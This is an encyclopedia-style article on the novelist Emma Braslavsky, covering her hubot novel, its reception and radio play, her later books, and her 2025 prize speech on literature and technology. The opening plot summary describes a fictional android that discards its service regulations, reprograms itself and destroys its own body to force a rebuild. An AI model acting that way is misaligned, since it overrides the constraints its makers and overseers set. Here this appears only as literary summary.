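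In Mannai's summary, the ending takes the idea of changing sex literally. Roberta discards her service regulations and writes new programs for herself. She destroys her female body with a filleting knife so that the technicians will have to rebuild her, and they turn her into a copy of Lennard. Beata has asked for this, and Roberta has come to feel that she really is Lennard. Mannai reads the final part as an emancipation but wonders how far it goes, since Roberta is still pursuing the goal her makers gave her. Another reason for doubt is that Roberta has herself rebuilt to a lover's wishes, though she is the only hubot in the book whom no lover ordered.

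The two translated samples cover about a fifth of the novel's 268 pages. They are enough to judge the humour, the invented technology and how a scene works, and they include a lie that Roberta tells, but they are not enough to determine the novel's view of people and machines. The English sample ends with Roberta on the floor beside Cleo's sofa, convinced that humans and hubots have to get along. Readers who stopped there might expect a gentle story of reconciliation and would not expect the filleting knife that appears later.

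### Critics, prizes and the radio play

Suhrkamp, the novel's publisher, selected ten reviews to quote, all of them favourable. Paul Jandl in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung called the novel intelligent. Julia Dettke, writing for ZEIT ONLINE, found it very funny at times but deep enough for tragedy, and topical without pandering to its readers. In the Tagesspiegel, Sarah-Maria Deckert praised how the novel uses Roberta's analytical gaze, with its "sociological and neo-feminist observations", to examine what makes someone human.

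Harald Klauhs of Die Presse admired Braslavsky for expressing her pessimism about humanity's future "with literary means alone". He may be right about her outlook, but the novel's bleak plot is weak evidence that she is a pessimist, and the book contains many jokes.

The critics also differ about the style. Rolf Löchel, on the review site literaturkritik.de, called it laconic and free of frills. Cornelia Geißler of the Frankfurter Rundschau found it funny in some places and over the top in others, and meant this as praise. Geißler's description is more accurate. On the first page the city bares its long legs and then turns into a glowing spider, and in the bar a man's arm falls on the counter like a butcher's knife. Some of this imagery suits a narrator who stays close to Roberta, a machine with too much data and no taste of its own, but the spider comes before Roberta appears, and a reader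 could reasonably find the prose overloaded.

The scholar Mannai compares the novel with Kazuo Ishiguro's "Klara and the Sun", Ian McEwan's "Machines Like Me" and Martina Clavadetscher's "Die Erfindung des Ungehorsams" ("The Invention of Disobedience"), looking at who speaks, who looks at whom, how each book describes bodies and who has the power to act. She finds that people in all four books push artificial humans into fixed roles, mostly to serve human needs. In Braslavsky's Berlin, sexual assault on a hubot is common and not a crime, yet Roberta causes a scandal when she injures a drunk man who will not let go of her. This is Mannai's clearest example, and it depends much less on interpretation than her remarks about what short hair and glasses symbolize.

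Braslavsky adapted the novel for radio, and the Bavarian public broadcaster BR first aired the play in 2022. Lorenz Schuster directed it and wrote the music, according to File 770's *Kurd Laßwitz Award 2023 Finalists* (2023). The play won the award, a German science fiction prize, according to Locus' *2023 Kurd Laßwitz Preis Winners* (2023). An expert jury chose the winner, though the nomination itself meant little because all seven radio plays proposed that year became finalists.

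Mannai also credits the play with two honours, a 2019 prize from the business club of the Literaturhaus Stuttgart and a place on the 2020 longlist for the Wetzlar fantasy prize. Both came before the broadcast, so they must have been for the novel. Suhrkamp has also sold the Italian rights to a publisher it lists as La conchiglie di Santiago.

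## Later work, fellowships and her own statements on technology

By 2020, the year after the robot books came out, Braslavsky was working on "Erdling" ("Earthling"), a novel about aliens. The Berlin Senate gave her a working stipend for it that year, and in 2021 she won the Harald Gerlach scholarship, a Thuringian literature grant, to support it. Villa Aurora lists both awards and the libretto she wrote in 2022 for "Neuro-Moon: Manage Your Memories", a chamber opera by the composer Sara Glojnarić that premiered in Freiburg in May 2023. Judging by its title alone, the opera seems to combine technology with memory, the subject of her first two novels.

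"Erdling" followed in November 2023 (the University of Erfurt mistakenly gives 2024). Its heroine, Emma Erdling, is always broke. With help from a childless great-aunt, she has set up as a private detective in the most expensive part of the city under the name Andreas von Erdling, though she never meant to solve a case. She prefers to play a tough left-wing investigator on social media, until a wave of online outrage destroys her presence there. In Suhrkamp's summary, the politician Oskar Lafontaine comes to her office the next day and tells her that aliens have abducted his wife, Sahra Wagenknecht, and that he wants her back whatever it takes. Wagenknecht is also a well-known politician in real life.

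The search takes Emma to the Berlin of the 1920s and to several planets, with an unearthly guide called Angelika. At a party she meets the young Thomas Mann in white cotton underpants, and he puts on one of Angelika's lace nightgowns. Emma also begins to wonder whether Wagenknecht, the radical communist, is a version of herself that she shut down when she rebelled against the GDR as a teenager. This is very close to Braslavsky's remark that at the embassy in Vienna she felt she could have been anything. The heroine also shares Braslavsky's first name, and the 2025 prize jury called the novel playfully autofictional, meaning that it mixes the author's life with invention.

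Angelika, an alien tour guide, lectures the earthlings on truth. She dislikes the word "lie", blames Aristotle for the habit of sorting everything into yes or no, zero or one, and holds that facts are only minimally truer than invented realities. Braslavsky later made part of this complaint in her own name, when she told an audience in Erfurt that people have longed for clear answers at least since they "camped" with Aristotle for a while. So she probably shares Angelika's dislike of either-or thinking. There is less reason to think she shares Angelika's view of facts, since in the same speech she treats the crimes at Buchenwald as facts in the ordinary sense.

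### "Gummi", the novel about rubber

In 2024 Braslavsky had two fellowships for her next novel, "Gummi" ("Rubber"). She was at Villa Aurora from July to September, and in November she took up a scholarship at the research library in Gotha, Thuringia. The novel is about Charles Goodyear, the American inventor who worked out how to make rubber durable. His two wives, Clarissa Beecher Goodyear and Fanny Wardell Goodyear, tell the story.

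Villa Aurora describes the book's subject as Goodyear's vision of the future and adds that the women's influence on his success has gone unnoticed. This was still a premise, because Braslavsky was only planning her American research on them. The University of Erfurt puts more weight on religion, calling both wives God-fearing Protestants and saying the book deals with utopian thinking, faith, hope and relentless research. Unlike the schemes in "Agent Zukunft", Goodyear's worked, and rubber is now widely used.

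As of late 2026, there is no evidence that "Gummi" has been published. In July 2026, "Erdling" was still the newest title on Suhrkamp's list of her books. By then she had finished a novella, "Dialogue", and was due to read from it in public that month.

### The Thuringia Literary Prize

Braslavsky received the prize in Erfurt on 5 September 2025 for her work as a whole. The state of Thuringia, a savings-bank foundation and the Thuringian literary council award the 12,000-euro prize every two years to writers who have a connection with the state or write about it. Earlier winners include Lutz Seiler and Ingo Schulze.

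The jury called her a masterly humorist with a sharp eye for the present. It found irony and a little black humour in the hubot novel, which it said is set in 2060, and described her texts as "political in the best sense". It also applied the critic Maike Albath's phrase "new realism" to her work. The jury seems to mean that she invents odd worlds to examine the present one critically, though the label is surprising for a writer whose latest novel includes an alien abduction.

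Thuringia's culture minister, Christian Tischner, gave his own reasons for the award in Suhrkamp's *Emma Braslavsky Receives the Thuringia Literary Prize 2025* (2025). He cited rootlessness after the collapse of East Germany, the search for a more just world and climate change before artificial intelligence, which he said is "radically transforming our lives". He thought her visions of the world were often negative, but that humour and irony gave her heroes' desperation a positive twist. Neither he nor the jury treated her mainly as a writer about robots.

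### What she argued in Erfurt

In her acceptance speech, which Literaturland Thüringen printed in full, Braslavsky defends literature as something a society needs to survive. Much of the speech is about technology, starting with writing. In the "Phaedrus", Plato warned that writing could make people forgetful and stupid. Braslavsky answers that people can learn from this warning today only because somebody wrote it down.

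She then describes how writing freed storytellers from relying on formulas that were easy to remember, so they could build long plots and individual characters. Poets could revise a poem a hundred times. Later authors could take up the questions of earlier ones, which she traces from Homer through Sophocles and Shakespeare to Goethe.

This is a good answer about humanity's memory but a weaker one about any individual's. Somebody who writes everything down may well remember less, as Plato feared, even while libraries fill up. Braslavsky's comparison with the present is also unfinished. She says that people are once again passing through the eye of a needle, in an upheaval that is both technological and cognitive. The success of writing despite the warnings seems a reason to be relaxed about the new machines, but later in the speech she shares Plato's kind of worry, about shrinking attention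 spans and algorithms that filter how people see the world.

Braslavsky next claims that literature is a laboratory for possible futures, because writers often play through a development long before politicians and scientists discuss it. She cites George Orwell on the surveillance state, Aldous Huxley on genetic manipulation and numbing consumption, and Margaret Atwood on religious fundamentalism as a political force. She chose these successes with hindsight, and a fair test would also count the many novels whose futures never arrived. She also overstates Orwell's foresight when she says that the technology for a surveillance state did not exist at the time, since the police could already tap telephones. Still, a novel can help people think about a choice even if its forecast is wrong, and "laboratory" describes that use better than it describes prophecy.

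She most values "ustopian" works, which are both utopian and dystopian, because they show what could go wrong and also what would be possible. She thinks people in every age live in ustopian conditions, using new technologies to rescue themselves into a new era and then fighting the collateral damage. This is the closest she comes in the speech to a general view of technology, and she does not say there whether the rescue is usually worth the damage.

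Her main example is Kurd Laßwitz, the pioneer of German science fiction after whom the prize for her radio play is named. He lived in Gotha, which she says was his refuge from Prussian repression. His novel "Auf zwei Planeten" ("On Two Planets", 1897) describes a meeting between humans and a more advanced civilisation from another planet, and Braslavsky reads it as an ethics for encounters between unequal partners. She also admires the engineering of his spaceships, which run on antigravity but follow realistic orbits, and says this precision influenced rocket pioneers such as Wernher von Braun.

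She complains that universities long ignored speculative literature and that most prizes for it, even the Hugo Award, come with no money. She jokes that technology today looks as if the companies had used William Gibson's "Neuromancer" or Karel Čapek's "R.U.R." as templates for their business plans, and that perhaps writers should demand licence fees retroactively. "R.U.R." is a play about robots that kill humans, so the joke suggests that she thinks the industry has mistaken warnings for instructions. She does not develop the thought or name any company.

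### Empathy, algorithms and Buchenwald

Braslavsky also says that neuroscientific studies prove what bookworms have long known, that regularly reading complex texts develops empathy. She adds that readers have to create the images themselves, and that this trains regions of the brain that lie idle when people passively watch a screen, but she names no study. Simply comparing readers with non-readers could not establish that reading develops empathy, because people who are already curious about other minds may be more likely to read novels. An experiment that gave people a story and tested them an hour later would deal with that problem, but it would be weak evidence about the effects of years of reading. Brain scans have a further weakness, because activity in a region associated with empathy does not show that anyone goes on to treat other people better.

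She gives the most serious counterexample herself. Weimar, the town of Goethe and Schiller, is within sight of the Buchenwald concentration camp, whose grounds contained a tree known as the Goethe oak. SS officers who murdered people during the day read Goethe in the evening. She concludes that culture does not automatically protect anyone and that education alone is not enough.

That leaves the claim that barbarism becomes even more likely without literary education and training in empathy. The example of the SS officers doesn't refute this, since a habit can lower a risk without removing it, but it doesn't support it either. Defending the claim would require comparing societies that read a lot with similar ones that read little, and Germany before 1933 would be an awkward case. Braslavsky raises the subject because a right-wing populist party had become the strongest force in Thuringia,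 which she thinks gives writers there a special responsibility.

Toward the end she says that a book gives people what algorithms can never teach them: the art of empathy, the beauty of ambiguity and contradiction, and the value of slow thinking. By "algorithms" she most likely means social media feeds, since she has just been talking about filtered world views and earlier complained that complicated subjects now come in bites of 280 characters. Her claim is plausible as a complaint about feeds, although "never" is a strong word.

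The claim that empathy is forever beyond an algorithm, if applied to language models, would run into an objection from Bajohr and Cotten in their introduction to *Schreiben nach KI* ("Writing after AI"), a 2025 anthology to which Braslavsky herself contributed. They mock humanists who gloat over whatever machines still do badly. Bajohr and Cotten argue that people once treated reason as the mark of the true human being and used it to look down on women, children, non-white people and animals. Now that computers have taken over much of the reasoning, the humanists have chosen emotion, creativity and instinct as the new mark, though they once despised them. Anyone who says empathy is forever beyond an algorithm should at least explain why it will stay exclusive to humans when reasoning did not.

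The same introduction also gives her some support. Bajohr and Cotten had some of the English contributions translated with the help of AI. One author had playfully described texts with a series of verbs usually used for ghosts, and the machine turned this into serious statements about ghosts. The ambiguity was lost, which is the kind of loss Braslavsky fears. This is a single example from systems that are now out of date, and newer ones may well do better.

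Her own contribution to the anthology is titled "Blöde Ziege", an insult roughly equivalent to "silly cow". The editors had asked writers early in 2024 about their experience with language models and what they expected from the technology. The editors report that the answers include arguments for and against using AI and reach very different conclusions, so her inclusion in the book does not show which side she takes.

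Although Braslavsky contrasts books with algorithms, she also says in the speech that an "I" in literature can go on learning because it listens to a "you", and at times also to a forest, a river or a machine. She evidently thinks a machine can be worth listening to, at least when a writer gives it a voice. Baltschev was more combative at the same ceremony and, unlike Braslavsky, assured the audience that human brains need not fear competition from artificial intelligence and that Braslavsky's work came exclusively from the natural kind.

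### A fund for publishers

Braslavsky ends the speech with a proposal that she calls a bold and ustopian hypothesis. Germany supports theatre, film and radio drama with public money, and all three depend on literature for their stories. But publishers are private companies, so commercial criteria decide which texts reach the public. She suggests diverting 2.50 euros from every payment of the broadcasting fee, which households pay to finance public radio and television, for three to five years. The money would go to a foundation that helps fund books whose value to society doesn't appear in a company's accounts. It could also help newspapers' arts pages pay critics decently again.

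Every million households would contribute 2.5 million euros per payment. She doesn't say whether a payment means a month's fee or a quarterly bill, which makes a threefold difference to the total. She also doesn't say who would choose the books. That is the main difficulty, because a committee spending public money can have tastes as narrow as a publisher's.

The broadcasters would lose out, and her own career supports their case. NDR and SWR, which depend on this fee, commissioned the project that produced her best-known story, and BR broadcast the radio play of her novel. Braslavsky also has an interest in the matter as a Suhrkamp author, and she thanks the publisher a moment later. None of this makes the idea a bad one, and she offers it mainly to get people thinking about a solution.

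This fund is the only public policy she proposes in the speech. She takes no position on how dangerous artificial intelligence is or on whether governments should regulate it. She does not mention hubots or her two books about them.

### Conversations with specialists

Braslavsky has discussed robots in public since at least May 2020, when she read from the hubot novel in a livestream from the Museum for Communication in Berlin and talked with Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher, mathematician and programmer. The ZfL, a Berlin centre for literary research, announced the event in *Partner oder Polizei?* (2020) ("Partner or Police?") as a discussion of neighbourhood and life with intelligent machines. The announcement describes the people in the novel as under police surveillance by humanoid machines, which makes the book sound more like Orwell than it is, since Roberta's police work is mostly about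 funeral bills.

She talked with the writer Deniz Utlu at the Gorki theatre in Berlin about a future ruled by algorithms and what it means to be a person once AI exists, according to Gorki's *Prosa der Verhältnisse #15*. She has been a regular guest at a Stuttgart congress on science fiction and the future. Cyber Valley's *Next Frontiers. Applied Fiction Days* announced a conversation there with Manfred Hild, who runs a neurorobotics laboratory, about the individual's chances in a future that depends on community spirit.

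On 4 June 2025 Braslavsky opened the congress with Oliver Bendel, a philosopher of technology. University of Stuttgart's *Human 2.0* (2025) announced a lecture by Bendel on the universal robot, a machine as strong as an industrial robot and as adaptable as a person, followed by a conversation with Braslavsky. In Bendel's view, two-legged robots such as Digit and Figure 02 had not reached that point, but large language models were helping to lay the foundations. The organisers praised Braslavsky as a "well-informed interviewer", so her role was probably more to ask questions than to answer them.

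These announcements give the organisers' topics and do not quote her, so they are not evidence of what she thinks about robots, love or loneliness. Unlike the experts known to have helped with her 2016 novel, Hild and Bendel both work on robots for a living. The dated public conversations with such specialists all took place after she had published her robot fiction, though she may have met some privately before then.

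The most recent event was a reading from "Dialogue" on 8 July 2026, followed by a talk about humans and AI with the literary scholar Stephanie Catani. The University of Würzburg's *DIALOGUE. Book talk with writer Emma Braslavsky* (2026) vaguely described the topic as "recoding between ecology, humanity and digital neural resonance fields".
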